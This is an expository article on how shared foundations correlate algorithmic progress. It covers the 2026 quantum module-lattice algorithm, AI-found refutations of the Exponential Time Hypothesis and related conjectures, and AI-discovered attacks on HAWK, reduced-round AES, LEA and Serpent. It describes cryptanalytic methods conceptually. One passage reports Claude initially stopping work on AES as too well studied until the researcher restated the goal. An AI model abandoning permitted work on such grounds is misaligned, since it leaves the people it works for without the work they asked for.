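The correlation r between tasks depends on the period over which progress is measured. Yearly progress on polynomial factoring, knapsacks and RSA would have shown little correlation outside the early 1980s, although all three eventually gained from the same method. Over twenty-year windows, the correlation would have been plain. A common factor can be undetectable in annual data if people need years to adapt it to each task.

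Researchers are still adapting LLL. *An LLL Algorithm for Module Lattices* (Lee, Pellet-Mary and colleagues, 2019) extends it to the kind of lattice that modern encryption uses. The extended version reduces the problem for many blocks of coordinates to the problem for two. It then needs an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that solves another hard problem, finding the closest point in a different lattice.

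### Why the new standards share a foundation

By the time of the Estonian flaw, cryptographers were also using lattices for defence. Many lattice schemes rest on learning with errors (LWE), a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography* (2026) gives a small example. Two secret numbers, a = 2 and b = 3, satisfy 2a + 3b = 13 and a + 4b = 14, which are easy to solve. If small hidden errors change the published answers to 14 and 13, the same algebra gives the wrong values, a = 3.4 and b = 2.4. Real schemes use hundreds of secret numbers and work with remainders. The possible error-free answers form a lattice, and the published answers are a point slightly off it, so recovering the secret means finding the nearest lattice point.

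An unstructured lattice has no pattern beyond being a lattice, so describing one takes a large table of numbers. A structured lattice takes far fewer. In the kind that matters here, coordinates come in blocks of n, where n is a power of two, and each block lists the coefficients of a polynomial. Multiplying by x shifts a block one place and flips the sign of the number that wraps around. With n = 4, the block (3, 1, −2, 5) becomes (−5, 3, 1, −2). Every lattice vector therefore has n rotated copies of the same length, and one row of numbers determines n rows of the table.

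A module lattice has k such blocks, where k is its rank, n is its degree, and n × k is its total dimension. This structure makes encryption faster and keys shorter. The smallest version of FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, has a public key of 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 bytes for ML-KEM-512.

ML-KEM is the standardised form of Kyber, which NIST chose in 2022. It sets up secret keys, while ML-DSA signs messages. Both rest on Module-LWE, the version of LWE for module lattices, with the same degree of 256. A third lattice scheme, FN-DSA, also signs messages but rests on a related problem called NTRU. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH among the software that supports ML-KEM or uses it in its protocols.

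### The algorithm of November 2026

Ryan explains that the most practical attacks on these schemes essentially ignore the structure of a module lattice and treat it like any other lattice of the same dimension. Anthropic's algorithm exploits that structure. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November. Anthropic also formalised the papers in the proof checker Lean.

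The algorithm runs on a quantum computer and takes about n^(poly(k) log n) steps, where poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial in n, which means slightly faster growth than any polynomial and far slower growth than an exponential. Since n = 2^(log₂ n), the same expression can be written as

2^(c · (log₂ n)²),

where the multiplier c contains poly(k) and the unstated constants. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises (log₂ n)² only from 64 to 81. An exponential attack whose exponent is proportional to n would see that exponent double.

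The multiplier c is large, however. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need to break ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few. At n = 256 the formula gives 2^(64c), so c must be more than about 15.6.

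A rough calculation shows where the attack would become faster than older attacks. It assumes that c is 16, which is generous to the attacker, that the rank stays at 2, and that older attacks take 2^(n/2) operations. At n = 256, older attacks would therefore take 2^128 operations, about the strength ML-KEM-512 is designed to provide.

| Degree n | Older attacks | New attack with c = 16 |
|---|---|---|
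| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^2704 |
| 65,536 | 2^32768 | 2^4096 |

If c is 16, the new attack first becomes faster than earlier attacks at a degree of 8,192, where it still takes 2^2704 operations. The real c is higher, so the degree must be higher too. Computer scientists call this a galactic algorithm, because it is faster only on inputs too large ever to occur.

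ML-KEM gains security by raising the rank k from 2 to 3 or 4 while keeping the degree n at 256, and ML-DSA also adds blocks. A higher rank doesn't help the new attack catch up with the older ones, because their exponent grows roughly in proportion to k, while its exponent grows as poly(k), which is presumably at least as fast. FN-DSA uses larger degrees, 512 and 1,024, but these are also far too small for the new attack to catch up.

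### How experts read it

The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson wrote about the result when little more than the paper's title was public. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he concluded that Ring-LWE (the one-block version) and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". He added that the attack was no imminent danger, because it needs a quantum computer and has huge constants.

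Once the paper was available, Aaronson added that the algorithm's running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. Tsai (2026) quotes this update in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, including its statement that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank. This is a large correction. Under the first reading, the whole family of problems was easy for quantum computers, but the algorithm is quasi-polynomial only when the rank is fixed.

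Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to Reuters. It still called them two of "the strongest public key algorithms available", Otto reported. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimated that the algorithm would take longer to run than the life of the galaxy.

The three companion papers, by contrast, strengthen the theoretical case that unstructured lattice problems are hard. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the models searched for attacks, and CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they attempted and how much effort they spent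 on each system.

Cryptographers had reason to be careful with such a claim. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Chen (2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE, then withdrew the claim after others found an error in one step.

### Shared foundations as a cause of correlation

A fast enough algorithm for Module-LWE would break both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, although they do different jobs. Suppose that each of three lattice standards has a 2% chance of being broken within a decade. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three are broken is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If half of each risk comes from a problem that all three share, the chance is slightly above 1%, more than a thousand times higher. The expected number of broken standards is 0.06 in both cases, but the correlation between any two breaks rises from 0 to about 0.5.

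The correlation applies only to attacks on the problem that the schemes share. An attack on a detail of one design may not affect related schemes. For example, Claude weakened the lattice signature scheme HAWK in July 2026 without affecting any production system, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Similarly, the attack on SIKE did not solve the general isogeny problem.

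A faster algorithm for one problem may not help solve another, even when a proven reduction connects them. In 2004 Regev reduced a version of the short-vector problem to the dihedral coset problem, in which a solver receives quantum states that all hide the same secret and has to recover it. The reduction also covers LWE, which Regev introduced a year later. A polynomial-time solution that needs only polynomially many states would therefore break lattice encryption. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem with Smooth Modulus* (Gupte, 2026) gives a much faster algorithm for one version of the problem, but it does not break lattice encryption because it needs a quasi-polynomial number of clean states and the known reductions supply only polynomially many.

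Gupte's paper also resembles the history of LLL in that it adapts an earlier method to new cases. Fast methods for this version of the problem first worked when the modulus (the number at which the arithmetic wraps around) was a power of two. A 2021 paper by Castryck and three colleagues extended them to a power of two times one other prime. Gupte's algorithm handles any modulus whose prime factors are all small. Odd primes introduce unwanted terms that don't arise with powers of two, and removing those terms required a new procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol found the main result in a conversation with Gupte in July 2026. If AI can routinely make such adaptations, an insight like LLL might reach its other uses within months instead of decades, and annual measurements would then show the correlation. One example is weak evidence that it can, especially as Boucher, Fouque and Shen obtained a similar result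 for prime-power moduli at about the same time.

The obvious way to keep schemes from failing together is to build them on different foundations. NIST has already picked HQC, which rests on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. CIRG recommended standardising more schemes of diverse design, even if they are less efficient, and combining schemes with different foundations in hybrids. Aaronson took some comfort that current systems don't use Module-LWE alone. Adding a second scheme protects against an attack on ordinary computers, but much less against this quantum attack. The second scheme is usually elliptic-curve encryption, which a quantum computer able to run the new attack could break with far less effort.

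### From an asymptotic jump to a practical one

The result of 30 November 2026 did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, or lower their security in bits, because the best known attacks on them are the same as before. It is still one of the largest jumps in the history of lattice cryptography in how a problem's difficulty grows with its size. An aggregate that records only the computation needed to attack deployed systems would not reflect it.

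The delay between theory and practice varied widely among the early uses of LLL. Polynomial factoring had its theoretical breakthrough in 1982, but most of the practical benefit came twenty years later, from a different use of LLL. Knapsack ciphers had no such delay. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the size of the asymptotic improvement.

To match the older attacks on ML-KEM-512, somebody would have to cut the new algorithm's work by more than 870 bits, over seven times what Nimbus lost. But the multiplier c is in the exponent, so lowering it from 16 to 2 would reduce the figure in the table from 2^1024 to 2^128. If much of c comes from the rank, a better way of handling rank could close much of that gap in one step. CIRG expects improvements in the near future, but leaves open whether they will make lattices of the size in use easier to attack.

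## The Exponential Time Hypothesis, 2026: one algorithm that reaches many problems

For each later use of LLL, someone had to find a suitable lattice, which is partly why its effects took decades to arrive. An insight can spread much faster through a reduction, because once someone has translated problem A into problem B, any later method for B immediately works on A too.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found new algorithms for satisfiability, a problem into which computer scientists can translate thousands of others. The algorithms disproved a conjecture that hundreds of papers rely on. They also speed up the solution of many other problems in theory, but not in practice, because they are faster only on inputs too large for any computer to store.

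### Satisfiability and the hypothesis of 1999

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of on/off switches obeys every rule in a list. With three switches, for example, the rules might be "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules: the four with switch 2 on and the one with only switch 2 off. In 3-SAT, each rule mentions at most three switches, and it may require a switch to be off instead of on.

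With n switches, brute force tries 2^n settings. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a faster 1985 method by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618^n steps. That equals 2^(0.69n), so the exponent is smaller but still proportional to n.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. This conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is stronger than P ≠ NP, which implies only that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. A 3-SAT algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute ETH without contradicting P ≠ NP.

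### How a reduction carries a gain

Suppose we want to colour the points of a network red, green or blue so that linked points always differ. We can translate this into 3-SAT by giving each point three switches, one per colour. Each point gets one rule, "red or green or blue is on", and each link gets three, one per colour. The rule for red is "the first point's red switch is off or the second point's red switch is off".

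A triangle becomes 9 switches and 12 rules. Six settings of the switches satisfy every rule, one for each way to give the three points different colours. Adding a fourth point linked to the other three gives 12 switches and 22 rules, but no setting satisfies them all, because four mutually linked points need four colours.

The translation turns a network of n points into 3n switches. If 3-SAT with n switches takes 2^f(n) steps, colouring therefore takes about 2^f(3n), plus a little time for the translation. If f grows more slowly than n, so does f(3n), so a refutation of ETH also gives a method for colouring that takes less than exponential time.

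However, the translation must not enlarge the problem too much. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. The natural way to express connectedness uses about n log n switches. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor of roughly √log n, which is too little to make up for the larger formula.

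People also use reductions in the opposite direction. If 3-SAT translates into problem X, a fast method for X would give a fast method for 3-SAT, so under ETH no such method for X exists. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger.

### The refutation

OpenAI's model found its algorithm on 16 October 2026, and the company announced it on 26 October. Anthropic published a separate proof on the same day as the announcement. Its model had also found its algorithm on 16 October, Novaknown reported, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Both algorithms count the good settings, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and both take

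2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

steps, where O hides an unstated constant. The fraction log log n / √log n falls towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. Whatever constant c someone proposes, the exponent eventually drops below cn, so ETH is false.

Both companies formalised their results in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). This bound also refutes ETH. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for this bound. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem. Each proof counted steps on a theoretical machine, and by early November outside researchers had supplied the missing link to standard models of computation.

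OpenAI also recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to examine its result, and Williams brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. As of 28 November they had published no findings but had suggested a virtual meeting before the end of the year. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo called the refutation a shock and said most researchers had expected stricter versions of the hypothesis to be refuted first. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter, simpler proofs within two days of the announcement, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow links to in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

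### The main idea of the algorithm

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, used the three-switch puzzle, which has five good settings, to show how OpenAI's first method works. Each rule scores 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiplying the scores for each setting and adding the products over all eight settings gives 5.

The two rules share switch 2, so we can't count the two halves of the puzzle separately. To loosen the link, let the second rule read a blend in place of switch 2:

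(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3,

where T is a dial that we can turn. The score for "A or B" is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B), which also works for blends. Six settings obey the first rule. In the three with switch 3 on, the second rule scores 1. In the other three it scores 1 − T if switch 2 is on, which happens twice, and 0 if it is off. The total is therefore 3 + 2(1 − T), or 5 − 2T.

At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings between them and switch 3 has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has slope −2, so going from T = 1 to T = 0 raises the total from 3 to 5, which is the answer to the original puzzle.

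With many switches, the straight line becomes a curve that takes more readings to reconstruct. The algorithm computes the curve's value, slope and higher rates of change at several dial positions where the switches split into teams. Some links between teams always remain, so the algorithm lets a rule depend on summaries of other teams, such as how many of their switches are on, and tries every combination of summary values.

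Larger teams take longer to count, smaller teams need more summaries, and fewer dial positions require more rates of change. The proof is difficult mostly because it must keep all three amounts of work well below 2^n at once. OpenAI obtained its sharper bound differently, by combining small tables of numbers along a network. Majdoddin (2026) reports in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that Anthropic's algorithm also combines tables.

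### Where the gain begins

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithms stop trying every setting. The table method tries every setting on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables (switches) and clauses (rules). That number has 39,457 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. The dial method tries every setting up to about 2^(10^10) variables.

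A search that isn't exhaustive isn't necessarily faster. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for inputs with a limited number of rules per switch, and found that it guarantees no improvement on brute force until the total number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

The formula would not be useful even if its hidden constant were ideal. With a constant of 1 and natural logarithms, the exponent for a million switches would be 0.71n, which is higher than the 0.69n of the 1985 method.

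Majdoddin reworked Anthropic's algorithm within days and, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, lowered the size at which it beats the best older methods from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. But Majdoddin also proved that, for general 3-SAT, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat those methods below about 2^6000 variables, so a practical version would need a new idea. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

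### Which problems inherit it

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* names three problems that inherit a faster-than-exponential algorithm from 3-SAT, and other problems gain as well:

- Vertex Cover: find the fewest points that touch every link in a network.
- Independent Set: find the most points with no links between them. Clique, the search for the largest group of points that are all linked, is the same problem with links and gaps exchanged.
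- k-Set Cover: cover a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible, where each set holds at most k items.
- Three-colouring, by the translation above.
- Max-3-SAT with a limited number of rules per switch: obey as many rules as possible when no setting obeys them all. Majdoddin pointed out that this follows from either refutation.

Cluster Editing joined the list in November. The task is to split a network into separate groups, each fully linked inside, by adding or removing at most k links. No suitable translation existed, so *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) supplied one that keeps the formula's size proportional to k. So spreading the insight sometimes still takes human or AI effort, much as it did for LLL.

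The lower bounds that researchers had derived from ETH lost their justification all at once, but *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that many need only a tiny change. The paper replaces ETH with an older, weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. This conjecture rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^c) steps on an input of length L, for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because √log n grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

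For the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat map exactly once, ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The older conjecture still rules out exponents such as n^0.49. The refutation therefore affected many published results but changed most of their bounds very little.

### Two more hypotheses, two tiny gains

Two other standard conjectures were disproved in the same month, and the gain is easier to work out for them. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as 8, −3 and −5 do. The usual method sorts the list and then, for each number, sweeps through it once from both ends, which takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps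 for n points. Many researchers believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount.

In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers the running-time exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. Bill Gasarch had estimated that about 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to each, in a draft that appeared in the Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). A lower exponent for one problem in a group gives a lower exponent for all the others, so the paper improved dozens of problems at once.

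For a billion numbers, the old 3SUM method takes about 10^18 steps. Ignoring constants, the new one is faster by a factor of

(10^9)^0.0008 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017,

or about 1.7%. For shortest paths among a million points, the old method also takes about 10^18 steps, and the factor is (10^6)^0.0005 ≈ 1.007, a gain of about 0.7%. If each step of the new 3SUM method took even 2% longer, the gain would vanish. To double the speed, a list would need 2^1250 numbers and a network 2^2000 points.

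### Matrix multiplication

A faster matrix product could matter more for AI, because most of the computation in AI models is matrix multiplication. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reported that OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, with a proof formalised in Lean.

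A large AI model could plausibly use matrices with 10,000 rows and columns. At that size, ignoring constants, the new algorithm would be faster than the school method by a factor of 10,000^0.75, or 1,000, and faster than the previous record by a factor of about 10,000^0.12, or three.

These factors don't predict practical speedups. By the same arithmetic, the older methods with an exponent of 2.37 should be about 330 times faster than the school method at this size, but nobody uses them because their constants are far too large. The main exception among fast methods is Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which replaces eight block multiplications with seven. Its exponent is higher, at 2.81, but its constant is small enough that it sometimes helps in practice.

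If the new method takes C × n^2.25 operations, it beats the school method at n = 10,000 only if C is below 1,000. It would also have to use memory efficiently on AI chips and keep rounding errors small. None of this can be inferred from the exponent, so the proof alone is no evidence that AI will become cheaper to train or run. The history of earlier methods is a reason to expect that this one won't help at these sizes without substantial further work.

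If a later version halved the computation that matrix products take in practice, almost every AI model could do more with the same hardware, whatever its task. That would be a common factor in the sense defined earlier.

### Reach and size of gain

The number of problems an insight applies to is separate from how much it helps with each one. The table gives both, with gains in bits. The gains for 3SUM and shortest paths ignore constants.

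| Insight | Reach | Gain at a realistic size |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Nimbus | one cipher | 118 bits |
| Attack on SIKE | three schemes | about 65 bits for SIKE |
| 3SUM algorithm | a group of 15 to 20 problems | 0.024 bits |
| Shortest-paths algorithm | a group of 15 to 20 problems | 0.010 bits |
| Refutation of ETH | every problem with a compact translation into 3-SAT | none |

If an insight saves g bits on each of m tasks out of N, an equally weighted average falls by mg/N. A gain the size of the one for 3SUM on every one of fifty tasks lowers the average by 0.024 bits. A Nimbus-sized break on one of those tasks lowers it by about a hundred times as much.

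The correlation r from the first section doesn't capture this difference. If fifty tasks always improve together by 0.024 bits, their correlation is perfect, but their average hardly changes. A forecaster who learns that many problems share a foundation knows they may jump together, but not by how much.

The table doesn't show that broad insights must be shallow, because two effects would fill a list like this with small improvements even if broad and deep insights were fairly common elsewhere. First, the three refuted hypotheses each ruled out any improvement beyond a certain line, so even the smallest improvement past it made news. Second, problems with a wide reach attract many researchers, who may have found the large, easy gains long ago.

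A reduction can also carry over a large gain. Suppose someone found a method for 3-SAT that takes 2^√n steps. The translation above would then let us colour a network of 1,000 points in about 2^55 steps, which a large computer can manage, instead of the 2^1585 needed to try every colouring. Stearns and Hunt's conjecture would rule out such a method, but nobody has proved it.

The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, is an earlier example of an insight that was both broad and deep. It splits a signal into its frequencies in about n log n steps instead of n², which is roughly 50,000 times less work for a million samples. Engineers use it in audio, medical imaging and radio.

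## Claude's cryptanalysis and the open problems of 2026: many jumps with one cause

The fast Fourier transform and LLL each applied one idea to many problems. In 2026, many problems were solved within months of one another using ideas that had little in common, and the link between them was the solver. An early example came on 28 July, when Anthropic published attacks on a signature scheme and several unrelated ciphers, all found by Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model.

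### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a secret key signs messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. According to Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), NIST advanced HAWK to the third round of its search for additional signature schemes in May 2026 because it performed well and needs only integer arithmetic.

HAWK hides a very simple lattice behind an awkward basis. In a version small enough to do by hand, the secret key is the pair of vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1). The public key gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their overlap, 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. From these three numbers, anyone can work out that x times the first vector plus y times the second has a squared length of

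5x² + 6xy + 2y².

An attacker who finds two perpendicular combinations of length 1 can forge signatures. Here the two are x = 1, y = −1 and x = 1, y = −2. With HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, the attacker faces the same puzzle in 1,024 dimensions.

The real secret key is a two-by-two matrix of polynomials in a variable t. Each polynomial has n coefficients, where n is the number in the version's name. Polynomials have a symmetry that plain numbers lack. Replacing t with −t changes the sign of every odd power, but sums and products still work as before. Let B be the secret matrix and B′ the matrix after this replacement. Then B′ = BV for some matrix V.

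V is secret too, because it depends on B. But Straznickas and Weis showed in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that V satisfies linear equations whose coefficients anyone can calculate from the public key. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice with n dimensions instead of 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.

Most of the remaining steps already existed. V reveals a hidden symmetry of HAWK's lattice, and van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that knowing such a symmetry would halve the bits of security. In 2023, Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, had published a method that handles lattices of nearly this kind by solving short-vector problems in about half as many dimensions as the lattice has. Applied directly to HAWK, the method leaves problems in n + 1 dimensions, while a modified version applied to the new lattice leaves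 problems in n/2 + 1 dimensions. Earlier attacks in this line of work had used only a different symmetry, which replaces t with 1/t.

Halving the dimension roughly halves the exponent in the number of operations the attack needs. For HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers published as a challenge, Anthropic reports a drop from 2^64 to 2^38 operations. The paper's rule of thumb, 2^(0.292β) operations for β dimensions, gives a starting point of 2^62. Straznickas and Weis recovered two HAWK-256 keys with the full attack, each in a few hours on one 96-core server. HAWK-512 lost at least 42 bits of security, but breaking it is still far out of practical reach.

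The person running the project knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. According to Anthropic, this person mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of Claude worked in parallel. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside customers.

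Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours of the public announcement, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. HAWK would still be secure with larger keys, but it would be too inefficient to compete.

Specialists were already close to this attack. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas counted three or four earlier attacks that had come very close, and Daan van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing. On 30 July, Mureau and Pellet-Mary presented their own attack in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK*. It needs 3n/4 + 1 dimensions, as does a third attack they mention. For HAWK-512, that means 385 dimensions, compared with 257 for Claude's attack.

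In June, four other researchers proposed an attack that would break HAWK in polynomial time if several unproven assumptions held. Saarinen implemented it in two days with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at n = 8 and in none of 51 at n = 16, and Saarinen traced the failure to one of the assumptions. After Anthropic's announcement, Cong Ling, one of the four, wrote on NIST's forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". AI did get there first, but the other attacks came only days later.

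### Seven rounds of AES

The second main result concerns AES-128, which encrypts each 16-byte block in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Since 2013, the best attack on seven rounds, given 2^105 chosen plaintexts, had required about as much work as 2^99 encryptions.

That attack treats four rounds in the middle as a unit. The attacker arranges for 256 inputs to these rounds to differ in one byte, which takes every possible value, and records one byte of each output to get a sequence of 256 values. The four rounds can produce only a tiny fraction of all conceivable sequences, so the attacker can list the relevant ones in a table beforehand. The attacker then guesses the key bytes needed to undo the outer rounds, calculates the sequence from real ciphertexts and looks it up. A wrong guess almost never produces a sequence that is in the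 table.

Each key byte that the attacker has to guess multiplies the work by 256. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir noticed that one byte only changes the order of the values, so they ignored the order and no longer had to guess that byte. The 2013 attack still required guessing nine bytes, and Claude found a way to avoid guessing one of them.

Claude's method depends on how AES replaces one byte with another. The replacement table, called the S-box, takes a reciprocal in a number system with 256 elements and then applies a simpler step. As a result, the unknown key byte k acts on each value v roughly as 1/(v + k), and some ratios come out the same whatever k is. Ordinary fractions show the principle. For four numbers a, b, c and d, calculate

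(a − b)(c − d) / ((a − c)(b − d)).

For 1, 2, 3 and 5 the result is 1/3. Adding k = 1 to each number and taking reciprocals gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6, and the result is still 1/3. It is also 1/3 for k = 2. An attacker who compares ratios instead of values doesn't need to know k.

Nasr and Carlini call Claude's version a Möbius bridge in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. It uses more elaborate ratios that cover the whole set of values. At first, calculating these ratios took so long that it cancelled the saving. Claude then found several shortcuts, and the final attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, depending on how one counts. That is about 200 to 800 times faster than before. The attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, so nobody could carry it out.

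In the first runs, Claude stopped early, calling AES "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher replied that the goal was something new and worth publishing. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three substantive prompts, none of which contained a cryptographic idea. Claude had the main idea after those three days and refined it over a few more, at a cost of roughly $100,000. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a plain-language account of the result, notes that Claude didn't choose to study AES or decide to publish. People set the goal and built the software Claude worked in.

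Checking the AES attack took much longer than finding it. Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, spent nearly a month on it. They couldn't run an attack of 2^89 steps, so they tested it on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key, measured the speed of the main components, and used a proof in Lean to confirm that the table would reject wrong guesses. The HAWK attack was far easier to check, because the program recovers a secret key, which shows directly that the attack works.

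Here too, specialists had a similar idea. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), submitted to a preprint server on 29 July, uses the four-number ratio above to improve the same 2013 attack. Given the date, the work was probably under way before Anthropic's announcement.

### Other ciphers and the limits of the attacks

Anthropic also reported early results on LEA, a cipher for small devices, and Serpent, a finalist in the competition that AES won.

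| Target | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 gates | at most 2^108 gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 gates | at most 2^182 gates |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^99 encryptions | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 encryptions |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 plaintext pairs, 2^86 work | under 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | over 2^70 plaintext pairs, 2^90 decryptions | practical |
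| Salsa20, Poseidon, SHA-1 | various | less than 10 times better |

The gains varied widely. The attack on LEA went from impossible to routine, while the attacks on the last three targets improved by at most about three bits. Anthropic was still working out some details of the LEA attack, including why certain keys are harder to recover.

The cryptographer JP Aumasson, who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, thought the most significant finding might be that Claude found no attack on full AES. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) predicted that language models won't break any established scheme. Symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one secret key, have almost no mathematical structure to exploit, because their designers try to remove it. Nearly all attacks on them are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have explored extensively. Aumasson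 also quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who compared designing such a cipher to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. Green doubted that many more hours of intelligent effort would untangle the result.

The evidence so far mostly supports them. The AES attack relied on the S-box, the part of AES with the cleanest algebra, and HAWK is highly structured. LEA and Serpent fit less well, since both are symmetric ciphers and Claude made large gains on them. But full LEA has 11 more rounds than the version Claude broke, and full Serpent has 26 more. The module-lattice algorithm of November 2026 hasn't refuted Aumasson's prediction either, because it doesn't make the deployed standards easier to attack in practice.

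### Why it matters who made the break

Claude's attack on HAWK resembles Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE, but the two are very different as evidence about AI. Both removed dozens of bits of security from a candidate that had survived years of expert review, and both combined known results in a new way. Castryck and Decru succeeded because they knew a great deal about isogenies, and nobody would have expected them to improve the attacks on AES, LEA and Serpent in the same few months. Claude produced the HAWK attack and those improvements with one set of trained parameters, and Anthropic can run as many copies as it can pay for.

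Mureau and Pellet-Mary's paper presents an attack on HAWK from the same week as Claude's. The two attacks have much the same implications for somebody deciding whether to use HAWK, but only Claude's is informative about whether Serpent will be broken next.

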